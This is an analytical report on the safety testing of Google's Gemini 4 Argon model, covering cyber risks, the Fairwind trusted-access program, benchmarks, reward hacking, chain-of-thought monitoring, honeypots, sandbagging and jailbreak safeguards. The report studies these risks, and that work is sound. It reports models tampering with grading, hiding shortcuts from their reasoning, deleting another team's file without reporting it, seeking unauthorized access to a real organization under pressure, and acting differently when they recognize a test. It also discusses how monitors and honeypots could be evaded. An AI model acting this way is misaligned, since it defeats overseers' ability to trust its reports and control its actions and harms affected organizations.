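Manipulation experiments can't measure severe harm, because no ethical researcher would try to talk a participant out of essential medical treatment or their life savings. The experiments have to use milder outcomes, such as a changed opinion or a small decision about money. Someone who would move a few dollars in an experiment might be much more careful with a pension.

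An experiment could overstate the danger for other reasons. Participants have agreed to spend time talking with the model, which a stranger online might not do, and they hear no opposing view from friends or the news. The effect may also fade after a week.

It could also understate the danger. A participant might talk with a model for a few minutes, while some people talk with a chatbot every day for months and tell it things they wouldn't tell a friend. A model with information about someone's debts or illnesses could tailor its arguments to that person much more closely than a model without it.

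Small effects also matter in a large campaign. One that reached 50 million people and changed the behavior of one in a thousand would affect 50,000. A study would need far more than 10,000 participants to detect an effect that small, so a model could show no statistically significant effect in any experiment and still be useful to someone running such a campaign.

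## Cyber defense and the ability to attack

Google promoted Argon as a tool for cyber defense, but the skills that make it useful to defenders could also help attackers. That is one reason most customers had to wait 13 days for it. According to Riley, Kavukcuoglu wrote in the announcement that abilities at this level required a phased release.

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw in a program before they can exploit or repair it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls the use of language models for security inherently dual use. It adds that thresholds for extreme risk are hard to set because an ability that seems advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice.

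Giving attackers and defenders the same tool may change the balance between them. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that defenders have to protect every part of a large system, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But defenders usually have the source code and can test it openly, and only they can repair it.

Dual use also makes it hard to write a good filter. A hospital's security team and a thief could both ask Argon, in the same words, to check whether the hospital's website exposes patient records. A filter that checks only the wording has to block both requests or allow both. Google therefore kept cyber restrictions on the version of Argon that anyone can buy, and made a second version without them for organizations it had vetted.

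### The Fairwind Program

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026, four weeks before it announced Argon. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) described it as a limited-access program for governments and trusted partners. Members first got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller model for security work, to use in CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code. Google added Argon on 30 September.

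The program gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, to operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, power grids and banks, and to technology companies whose software many others depend on. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account teams, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct.

Riley reported on 30 September that more than 650 organizations had joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Flynn had given the same figure at the launch, so it doesn't show that the program grew in September. Fewer organizations may have had access to Argon, since Zorz (2026) wrote in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google was giving it to "a set of" trusted defenders.

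Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows members to use the models for authorized simulations of attacks, for analyzing malicious software, and for taking programs apart to see how they work, as long as the purpose is defense or academic research. Only members' internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams may have access. (Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission.) Each user must log in individually with phishing-resistant authentication, and the organization must track what its employees do. Members can't share or resell access.

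Google gave Argon Cyber Permissive, the version without cyber restrictions, to Fairwind members and its own internal teams. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this access as "guardrail-free", which is accurate for the model but not for the arrangement as a whole, because Google replaced automatic refusals with rules about who may use the model and for what.

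Rules like these become harder to enforce as membership grows. If each of 650 organizations had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of its access through a stolen account or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 48% (1 − 0.999^650). Google can reduce the damage by noticing misuse quickly and closing the account. But it can't make the program both very large and very secure, and a small program would leave out many of the organizations that most need help.

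### Finding, validating and patching a flaw

Google says Argon can find critical flaws, validate them and patch them without human help. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another.

A clinic's website might show a patient's record without checking who is asking for it. A model finds this flaw by identifying the missing check. It validates the flaw by confirming, on a test copy with invented patients, that a stranger can see a record. It patches the flaw by adding the check without locking out the doctors.

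| Step | Usual way to score it | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Share of known flaws found, and the number of false alarms | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Validating | Whether a demonstration works on a test system | Whether the flaw matters on a real system with other protections |
| Patching | Whether the demonstration now fails and the program's own tests still pass | Related flaws elsewhere, and code that people will struggle to maintain |

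The ability to find flaws is the easiest to overstate, because a model that flags every suspicious line will find many real flaws along with a large number of false alarms. Validation removes the false alarms, but it is also the step closest to an attack, since a working demonstration of a serious flaw may need little change before it can be used in one.

*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), disclosed on 21 October, reported critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The underlying mistakes were decades old, but showing that they could be exploited took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage. The team used frontier AI models to build working demonstrations for several applications in hours. It thanked OpenAI and the security company Calif for their work on the discovery, so the case is evidence about leading models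 in general rather than about Argon.

The same case shows the limits of scoring a patch by whether one demonstration stops working. Tzadik and colleagues described four exploitable bugs but said PHP's code contained other variants, probably including some that nobody was tracking. A patch that blocked only the four demonstrations would have left those variants in place.

Patching is often the slowest step, because people usually have to review the change and install it. Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer program curl, on the strain this causes. In May, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, averaging more than one a day. The reports were credible, detailed and written with the help of AI. If a project like curl has more good reports than it can handle, a model that only finds flaws adds to the backlog.

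### The flaw in hospital software

Google's main example of Argon's value to defenders came from Wiz, a cloud security company. Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and Google says earlier frontier models had missed it.

Wiz found the flaw through Scan for Good, a program that Luttwak and Nagli introduced on 24 September in *Scan for Good* (2026). With permission, the program's AI systems examine websites and other services that an organization has exposed to the internet. They look especially for combinations of settings and permissions that seem harmless individually but are dangerous together. When the AI finds a possible risk, Wiz's researchers test it only far enough to confirm that it is real. They then tell the organization privately and help fix the problem.

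The program had led to hundreds of repairs by that date. At one public hospital, anyone on the internet could take control of an alert channel to staff phones throughout the hospital. At a rail operator, a leaked database would have let an intruder change routes and schedules. These examples show that such flaws are common and that the program gets them fixed. But they predate Argon's announcement, and Luttwak and Nagli don't attribute them to Argon.

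The hospital-software flaw is a more direct example, but outsiders can't check it. Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, noted that Google hadn't named the vendor, and Zorz added that Google hadn't said whether the flaw had been patched. Keeping the vendor's name secret is sensible while hospitals are still exposed, but it prevents anyone else from judging how serious the flaw was or whether the earlier models had an equal chance to find it. A fair comparison would give each model the same tools, time and instructions.

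Wiz is not an independent source either. It is a Google subsidiary (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals and other critical*), and Google DeepMind was a partner in Scan for Good.

### The cyber benchmarks

CWE-bench tests whether a model can repair security flaws. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the kinds of mistakes that make software insecure. Argon scored 68% and tied for first with GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page later compared Argon's results with those of Carbon and some rivals.

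| Model | CWE-bench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 68.0% | 42.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% | 42.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 34.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.0% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% | 54.8% | 88.2% |

Opus 5.5 scored one percentage point below the tied leaders on CWE-bench. All five scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test of 100 tasks. If the test had 100 tasks, that gap was a single task, and Argon's score has a standard error of nearly five points. The result puts Argon among the best models at repairing flaws but can't show that it was better than the other leaders.

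Argon and Astra also tied on ExploitGym, which concerns exploiting flaws, and Astra led by two points on SEC-bench Pro, another test of work with software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had released Astra in September, so a model with similar cyber ability was already on sale when Argon came out.

Scores on these tests can also depend on which version of a model the testers used. A version with cyber restrictions may fail some tasks because it refuses them, so its score would be weaker evidence of what the unrestricted version can do.

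Google has two further tests of its own for finding flaws. One covers large programs in 20 programming languages. The other is a penetration test by Wiz, in which the model examines live websites without seeing their source code. According to Zorz, Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping what a site exposed, finding its flaws, and producing evidence that the flaws were real. This is the most relevant comparison for Fairwind members, who already had Flash Cyber, but it doesn't help them choose between Argon and a rival.

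### The 12 simulated attacks

Google also tested whether Argon could carry out a whole attack. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon solved all 12 simulated end-to-end scenarios, while the previous Gemini generation had solved five.

In an end-to-end scenario, the model must get from its first look at a target to the attacker's final goal. Google DeepMind (2025) gave reasons for testing complete attacks when it adapted MITRE ATT&CK, a framework security teams use to classify attackers' actions. A model might do well at several separate steps but fail to connect them, and that failure would protect a real target.

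Argon's improvement over the previous generation is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two generations were equally capable and the scenarios were independent, a gap this large in Argon's favor would occur less than one time in 400. Argon's exact success rate is much less certain. It solved all 12 scenarios, but it could still fail on up to about a fifth of similar ones (the lower limit on its success rate at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). The number of scenarios solved may also not show how many attempts each one took.

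Argon reached the top of the scale, so these scenarios can't show the most difficult attack it could carry out. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, the company's threshold for severe harm.

Earlier models had been approaching that level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cyber but did not give attackers enough help to reach the CCL. Argon continued this trend, which had already led Google to add safeguards.

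Cost matters as well as ability. The threat model for cyber attacks in Google's November 2025 *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covered how far a model would reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Skilled people can already carry out such attacks, but their time is expensive. An agent that wrote 10 million tokens during an attack would cost $200 in output charges at Argon's standard price. At that cost, a criminal group could afford to try many more targets, even if most attempts failed.

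#### What the simulations leave out

The simulations leave out active defenders, the people who watch a network for unusual behavior and shut intruders out. Without them, a model can make obvious mistakes and try again, whereas on a well-guarded network the first such mistake might end the attack.

A simulation also has to have a solution, while a well-maintained real network may offer no practical way in. Real networks tend to be larger and less orderly, and they change while an attacker is working. Argon's 12 out of 12 in simulation therefore doesn't mean it could break into every company's network.

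But many organizations have nobody watching for attacks. A small town or rural hospital may have no security staff at night, or none at all, so a simulation without defenders is fairly realistic for them. Attackers can also help a model when it gets stuck. The simulations may therefore overstate the danger to a large bank but reflect the danger to a small clinic reasonably well. Whether a criminal could use the public version of Argon this way depends on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks.

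### Google's exam and the outside testers

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the research firm Greyhound Research, objected that Google had designed and graded its own tests. The objection applies to most of the cyber evidence, because Google reported the results of the 12 scenarios and of its own test in 20 languages, and its subsidiary ran the penetration test and found the flaw in the hospital software.

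How much this matters depends on which way Google might be biased. A company that tests its own model for danger has a reason to find it safe, because a bad result means more safeguards and perhaps a later release. Google reported the less convenient result, which makes it more believable. However, strong attack skills are also a selling point for a company that offers its model to penetration testers, so Google had a commercial reason to present Argon as a big improvement on the last generation. The size of the reported improvement therefore warrants more caution than the verdict on the CCL.

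Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external tests of the model's cyber abilities, in addition to Google's own assessment. Zorz reported that external red teams had tested the safeguards against misuse, and that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. The external tests of ability address Gogia's objection, but the red-teaming of safeguards does not, since a model can have strong safeguards and still have dangerous abilities.

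Outside tests would be stronger evidence if the testers chose the tasks and published the results themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, did this for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on security puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The institute has tracked AI cyber abilities since 2023 with increasingly hard tests, so it can compare models from different companies. Results for Argon on the same simulations would let readers judge it without relying on a scale that Google built.

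### Did a 13-day head start help?

Fairwind members began getting Argon on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on 13 October. Flynn had called early access an "adaptation window" that would give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers could exploit new abilities. The idea is sensible, but Flynn did not estimate the benefit, and Google does not appear to have published how many flaws members found or fixed with Argon during those 13 days.

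The hospital-software flaw can't fill the gap. Google announced it on the day the head start began, so Wiz must have found it earlier.

The share of flaws that members could fix in only 13 days depends heavily on the speed of repair. For a rough estimate, suppose they found flaws at a steady rate and half of all flaws were still open 30 days after discovery. If repairs also happened at a steady rate, members would have fixed only about one in seven of their discoveries by 13 October. If half were still open after five days instead of 30, they would have fixed just over half. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from another Washington think tank, likewise describes these models as powerful for defenders when trusted access comes with quick prioritization and an effective way to make repairs.

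Flynn wrote that CodeMender could produce a verified patch in minutes where manual work took weeks. That would help a company that runs its own software. A hospital that depends on a vendor has to wait for the vendor's patch, then find a time to install it without interrupting care. Members did have one advantage because they could set up CodeMender in September, before Argon arrived.

The head start also protected defenders only from attackers who needed Argon. OpenAI's Astra was already on sale and matched Argon on Google's own cyber benchmarks, so an attacker who could get around OpenAI's safeguards had little reason to wait for Argon.

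Short periods of secrecy can work well when they concern a particular flaw. Before the PHP patch came out on 21 October, companies including Cloudflare, Microsoft and Google knew what they were defending against and had prepared protections for customers who couldn't install it immediately. Fairwind members had a better tool for 13 days, but they still had to find the flaws in their systems.

The delay may have helped Google more than it helped the defenders. According to Zorz, Google was still adjusting its safeguards with feedback from early testers when it announced the model, and better safeguards on the public version would protect people who never joined Fairwind. After the 13 days ended, members still had access to the version without cyber restrictions, which the public couldn't get. That access is probably worth more to them than the early start.

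*Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google also gave Carbon to vetted defenders first. They had it for 13 days, from 28 October until the general release on 10 November. Carbon scored almost 13 points higher than Argon on ExploitGym, so any defenders still working through Argon's discoveries from early October already had reason to search the same systems again with Carbon.

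## Shortcut-taking and loss of control

Besides testing whether people could misuse Argon for weapons and cyber attacks, Google tested whether it would misbehave without anyone asking it to. Argon took shortcuts in a small share of its coding work. It also passed nearly all of a set of challenges testing its ability to avoid detection and understand its own situation, but Google found no sabotage when it gave the model the opportunity.

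Shortcut-taking means getting a task marked as done in a way its author did not intend. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls it cheating, though it says the label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. Its examples include searching online for existing solutions and writing the expected answers directly into a program. Suppose a programmer asks for code that can sort any list and tests it on three lists. A model could pass all three tests with code that recognizes those lists and returns stored answers but can't sort anything.

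Models learn such habits in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which they attempt many tasks and an automatic grader rewards the attempts that succeed. This makes the rewarded behavior more likely. A shortcut that the grader doesn't detect earns the same reward as a real solution, and is often easier.

A few faked solutions are mainly a nuisance, but cheating may lead to worse behavior. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. The worst outcome is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can't easily stop it.

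### How often Argon takes shortcuts

In October, Google reported that Argon took shortcuts about 2% of the time on coding benchmarks. It also reported that, on rare occasions during training, the model tried to tamper with the grading of its work.

If a developer gave Argon 200 jobs similar to the benchmark tasks, it would take shortcuts on about four, and the developer would have to work out which ones. Shortcuts have little effect on Argon's benchmark scores. At a 2% rate, they would add at most two points to a score even if they all succeeded, and Argon's 77.9% score on DeepSWE has a standard error of nearly four points.

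A measured rate also depends on how well the checker recognizes shortcuts. If it caught half of them and flagged no legitimate solutions, a measured 2% would mean a true rate of 4%. If it caught 80% but also flagged 1% of legitimate solutions, the true rate would be about 1.3%.

Tampering with the grading is more serious than an ordinary shortcut, because a model that can set its own marks can get full marks for anything, and its developers can no longer tell whether training is working. Describing tampering as "rare" is only partly reassuring, because training can involve many millions of attempts. Something that happened once in 100,000 attempts would happen 100 times in 10 million. Successful tampering would also earn a reward, which would make the model more likely to tamper again unless developers closed the loophole.

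#### Argon's 2% and Neon's 2.45%

In November, Google reported a rate of 2.45% for Neon, supposedly the lowest in the Gemini 4 family. That seems to contradict the figure of about 2% for Argon. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, since Argon's exact rate would have to be between 2.45% and 2.5%.

The two figures most likely come from different measurements. If Google tested the whole family in November on newer tasks, or with a stricter definition of a shortcut, Argon could have scored above 2.45% on that test and about 2% on the October benchmarks. Neon would then have done better than Argon on the only test that included both. The gap of 0.45 points is also small. If each figure came from 1,000 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points.

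Outside results for Neon show how much the choice of tasks affects the shortcut rate. On 1 December, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its model tests. The tracker gives Neon a shortcut rate of 8.0%, more than three times Google's figure for the same model.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Google's 2% figure covers coding benchmarks, which may offer fewer chances to do this kind of damage.

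| Model | Shortcut rate in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, according to InternetUA. Neon's result is a poor guide to Argon's because models from the same company can behave very differently. Google released 3.8 Flash only 11 weeks before Neon, yet the two models' rates differ by almost 55 points.

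IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reported that when an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, gave Argon agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, the agents repeatedly tried to get unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The test shows that Argon can go far beyond its task under pressure, which a 2% rate on coding benchmarks would not suggest. It doesn't show how often Argon would do this in ordinary work, because few customers would tell an agent never to give up.

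Asking a model whether it took a shortcut doesn't work well. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) summarized a UK AISI study from before Argon's release in which every model tested cheated. When researchers asked about it, the models admitted the behavior and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute also found that reading a model's chain of thought was not enough to detect cheating.

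### The run that penalized the chain of thought

Developers nevertheless rely heavily on the chain of thought, because models often write down what they are about to do. A model might reason that the tests check only three lists and then decide to store the answers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) used one OpenAI model to read another's reasoning as it wrote code. Monitoring the reasoning could catch far more shortcuts than monitoring only actions and answers, and the monitoring model could be the weaker of the two.

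Google has a rule against going a step further and penalizing a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, and one of its own training runs shows why. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) drew attention to the result, which Google's safety report on Argon covers in a short passage.

#### What the penalty rewards

Suppose a grader gives one point for passing the tests and takes one away if the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut.

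| What the model does | Points for the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, it can earn a reward only by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Training therefore makes these silent shortcuts more common. This can happen without the model planning to deceive, because some attempts will by chance leave out the words that would reveal the shortcut, and only those attempts earn the reward.

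#### What happened in the run

Google did not set this up as an experiment. It went back to an existing small training run, which was not part of any model it released, to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought. As Cheng quoted the results:

- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the run.
- Words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning.
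- The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall in the second result is in words, and the three figures together suggest that the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell much less. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 open. If the total then rose by 26%, the model took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent and 80 open. On this rough estimate, open shortcuts fell by a tenth while silent ones quadrupled. The word count may have fallen further because the model mentioned a shortcut once where it used to discuss it at length.

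The model was taking more shortcuts, but anyone who tracked only the words would have thought the penalty was working well. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start and more than one in three at the end.

#### What one run can establish

Google compared this run with a similar one done after it had removed "thought visibility", which presumably means that the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In the second run, the frequency of words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than longer training, caused the fall in the first run.

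But two runs are a small sample. Training involves a lot of chance, and two "comparable" runs may differ in more than the penalty. Another run or a larger model could easily produce different figures, so the share of silent shortcuts won't necessarily triple whenever a developer makes this mistake. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because Baker and colleagues had warned of the same risk based on work with a different company's models.

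The run also doesn't show what share of its shortcuts Argon doesn't mention in its reasoning. Even at the start, before the penalty had much effect, the model in that run took about one shortcut in nine without mentioning it. If Argon is similar, a monitor that reads only its reasoning would miss about the same share.

Google's rule is sensible, but it takes care to follow. A developer who uses another language model as a grader might give it the whole record of an attempt, including the reasoning, and so penalize the reasoning by mistake. Training can also change the reasoning even when only the answers are graded. The same model writes both, so teaching it to avoid certain statements in its answers may make it avoid them in its reasoning too.

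Argon's chain of thought might also be less informative if the model can control what it writes there. Cheng reported that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at it than any current model. A model with this skill could leave something out of its reasoning and still act on it. This doesn't mean that Argon does so, but it makes reasoning with no signs of misbehavior weaker evidence of good behavior.

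Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah is more optimistic about the method. In an interview before Argon's release, which Wiblin summarized, he argued that reading the chain of thought would remain useful for longer than most people expect. The two views are compatible, because a monitor that misses a tenth of shortcuts is still well worth having, provided that nobody treats the lack of an alert as proof that the model took no shortcut.

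### Stealth and awareness of being tested

Google's tests for loss of control began by checking whether Argon was able to deceive its overseers, because a model that can't is not much of a threat even if it has bad aims. Argon passed 14 of Google's 15 challenges in stealth and situational awareness.

Stealth means acting without being noticed. A stealth challenge might give a model an ordinary job and a hidden second one, then check whether a monitor spots the second. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. A challenge might require the model to use the files around it to work out how often anyone reviews its work.

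Fifteen challenges are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Argon's true pass rate on similar challenges runs from 68% to almost 100%. Even 68% would be too high for Google to argue that the model lacked these abilities. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the tracked capability level (TCL), the lower of its two kinds of threshold, so it had to assess the remaining risk.

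There is now little doubt about Argon's ability, so the assessment depends more on whether it tends to misbehave and whether anyone would notice if it did.

#### The honeypot tests

A honeypot is a test that gives a model a tempting chance to do something wrong when nobody appears to be watching. For example, an agent fixing a program might come across a file that would let it switch off its own monitoring. Google found no sabotage in tests of this kind.

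Clean results can't rule out rare sabotage. If a model behaved well in 1,000 independent honeypots, its true rate of sabotage in similar situations could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million agent jobs with similar opportunities would include about 3,000 cases.

The result also depends on how well the honeypots were disguised, because a model that recognizes one may behave well there and differently elsewhere. If Argon recognized 90% of them, only 100 of the 1,000 clean results would be evidence of how it acts when it thinks a situation is real, and the upper limit would rise from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognized all of them, the tests would show only that Argon behaves well when it knows it is being tested.

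Argon may be able to tell when it is being tested. This takes situational awareness, and Argon did very well on other challenges that measure that ability. Those results weaken Google's evidence that the model is well behaved, because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

The effect can be large in other companies' models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, where it took a shortcut 34% of the time. Adding one sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, reduced this to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the older Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Measuring Fable 5.2 only in tests that it recognized would therefore have underestimated its shortcut rate by a factor of about five. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative.

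It would be useful for Google or an outside tester to run the reverse check on Argon, using the same honeypots with and without such a sentence. If Argon behaved equally well both times, either it is well behaved or it had recognized the honeypots even without the sentence. If it behaved worse without the sentence, the honeypots would be working, and their results would deserve more trust.

*Why do models task game* found a similar pattern in DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose shortcut-taking depended partly on what it believed about oversight and the grader's abilities. The paper also found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other models took shortcuts in ways that went beyond following instructions. Tests of such models therefore need to vary what the model believes about oversight.

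#### Underperforming on purpose

A model could also hide what it can do by deliberately failing a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, so Argon might have been able to pass the remaining challenge too. Sandbagging can't explain its 14 passes, because a model can't fake a pass on a challenge that is beyond it.

Sandbagging matters most when a low score is the reason for calling a model safe. A low score on a test of biology or AI research could mean either that Argon lacked the ability or that it held back. Developers can look for signs of holding back in the chain of thought, or train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast. Google's training run exposed a weakness in the first method, since a model that has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning might also leave out signs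 of holding back.

### What Google's verdict depends on

Google released Argon, so it evidently judged the remaining risk of losing control of the model acceptable. Its report sets out key assumptions behind the assessment in a separate section, which is good practice because the test results alone can't support that judgment.

The honeypots have to resemble the situations in which Argon might cause harm, and the model has to treat enough of them as real. Its chain of thought also has to reveal most of what it is doing. Finally, the harm from anything the tests missed has to be limited, either because Argon lacks access to important systems or because someone would stop it in time. Google's report covers this last point under "AI control", researchers' term for measures that should keep people safe even if a model is working against them.

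These protections could fail together. Suppose a harmful plan had a 10% chance of getting past the honeypots and a 10% chance of getting past the monitors. If the two were independent, the plan would get past both 1% of the time. But the situational awareness that lets a model recognize a honeypot may also let it work out what the monitors look for, and the chance of getting past both could then be close to 10%.

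The assumption about access is probably strongest for an ordinary customer, because an agent that edits one program in a sandbox can do little damage outside it. The assumption is weaker inside Google, where thousands of employees use Argon and agents have worked on the company's data centers and the kernel of one of its operating systems. The Trajectory Labs result also shows that an agent with internet access can cause trouble for an organization that never agreed to use it.

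According to Wiblin, Shah thinks that AI safety researchers put too much emphasis on testing models before release, but makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change a lot between versions. So a clean honeypot result for Argon is weak evidence about Carbon, even though Google built one from the other. Monitoring after release can also catch problems that no test covered, but only after they have happened.

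### Does Argon speed up AI research?

Google also assessed whether Argon could help build its successors. If a model made AI research much faster, the next model would arrive sooner and might speed up research even more. Developers and governments would then have less time to test each model before a better one replaced it. This is why the Frontier Safety Framework has a critical capability level (CCL) for AI research. When Google announced Argon, the Chinese outlet 新智元 asked in a headline whether Gemini 4 had already achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself.

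Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

The second finding helps explain the first. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 30 to write code, 30 to wait for training runs, and 40 to choose experiments, check results and decide what to do next. If Argon made the coding ten times faster, the project would still take 73 days, which is about 1.4 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would reduce it only to 70 days, because the other work would take just as long until AI could do it too.

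Google's overnight run on its own Python framework is consistent with this, because people still had to write the guidelines and review the code. A faster coding agent would have given them more code to review.

People could disagree, however, about what counts as "significant". A company whose research became 1.4 times as fast would do about 17 months of work in a year. Some people would call that significant, while others would reserve the word for a doubling. A speedup of that size could also be hard to detect, because Google can't observe what its researchers would have achieved without Argon. It could get a better estimate by randomly assigning research tasks to teams with and without the model and comparing how long the tasks took.

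Google has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much people remain involved, as it did with the cyber test results. Its claim that they do is still believable, because its own case reports describe so much human work.

If the finding rests mainly on how Google's staff work, sandbagging is a smaller concern than with benchmark scores, because Argon would have to hold back consistently across the work of thousands of employees, including tasks where a good result would be easy to recognize. The finding could go out of date quickly, though. It describes Argon in October 2026, and by early December Google had released Carbon and was using a stronger Gemini 4 model internally to prove new theorems.

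## Safeguards against misuse and outside checks

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's thresholds for severe harm in biology and cyber attacks, so it relies on safeguards to justify releasing the model.

### The layers

Dragan and Popa described Google's defenses against jailbreaks in their launch post. Punto Informatico summarized these as refusal training plus three real-time layers. The safety report also lists account enforcement.

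| Layer | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request, as Argon itself interprets it | Requests unlike those in its training |
| Input screening | The request and the conversation so far | Harm that only becomes clear later |
| Probes | Argon's internal signals | Short passages in very long inputs |
| Monitoring during the response | Argon's reasoning as it writes | Aims that the reasoning doesn't mention |
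| Account enforcement | A customer's behavior over time | Harm from a single answer |

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. Google reports that Argon declines to write code that exploits security flaws, for example. But the training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so Argon may still reveal it if it fails to recognize a request's purpose.

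Input screening uses separate, smaller models to check each request in the context of the conversation. These models have to be small because they run on every request, but their size makes them less capable than Argon at interpreting requests. They may therefore miss a harmful request that Argon can interpret correctly.

A filter also has to let harmless requests through. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. In 10 million requests, it would stop 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Google could catch more dangerous requests by making the filter stricter, but it would get more complaints like the one on its forum about "over-aggressive classifiers".

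#### How a probe works

A language model turns each token it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what it has worked out so far. A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, and training sets the weights (the w's) and the constant b so that dangerous requests get high scores. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. It may also catch a request that looks innocent, because it works from the model's internal representation of the words.

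Long inputs are difficult for probes. If a probe averages its scores over a prompt of 500,000 tokens, a dangerous passage of 500 tokens makes up only 0.1% of the average. If it uses the highest score instead, any one of the 500,000 scores can cause a false alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested several designs on requests related to cyber attacks. A design called multimax handled long inputs, but the probes worked well across different kinds of conversation only when the researchers also trained them on varied examples.

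Pairing a probe with a language model instructed to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the money. If the probe handles 98% of requests by itself, the more expensive model processes only one in 50. But a dangerous request that the probe confidently passes never gets the second check. Google has used the findings for probes in Gemini products.

#### Stopping a response and closing an account

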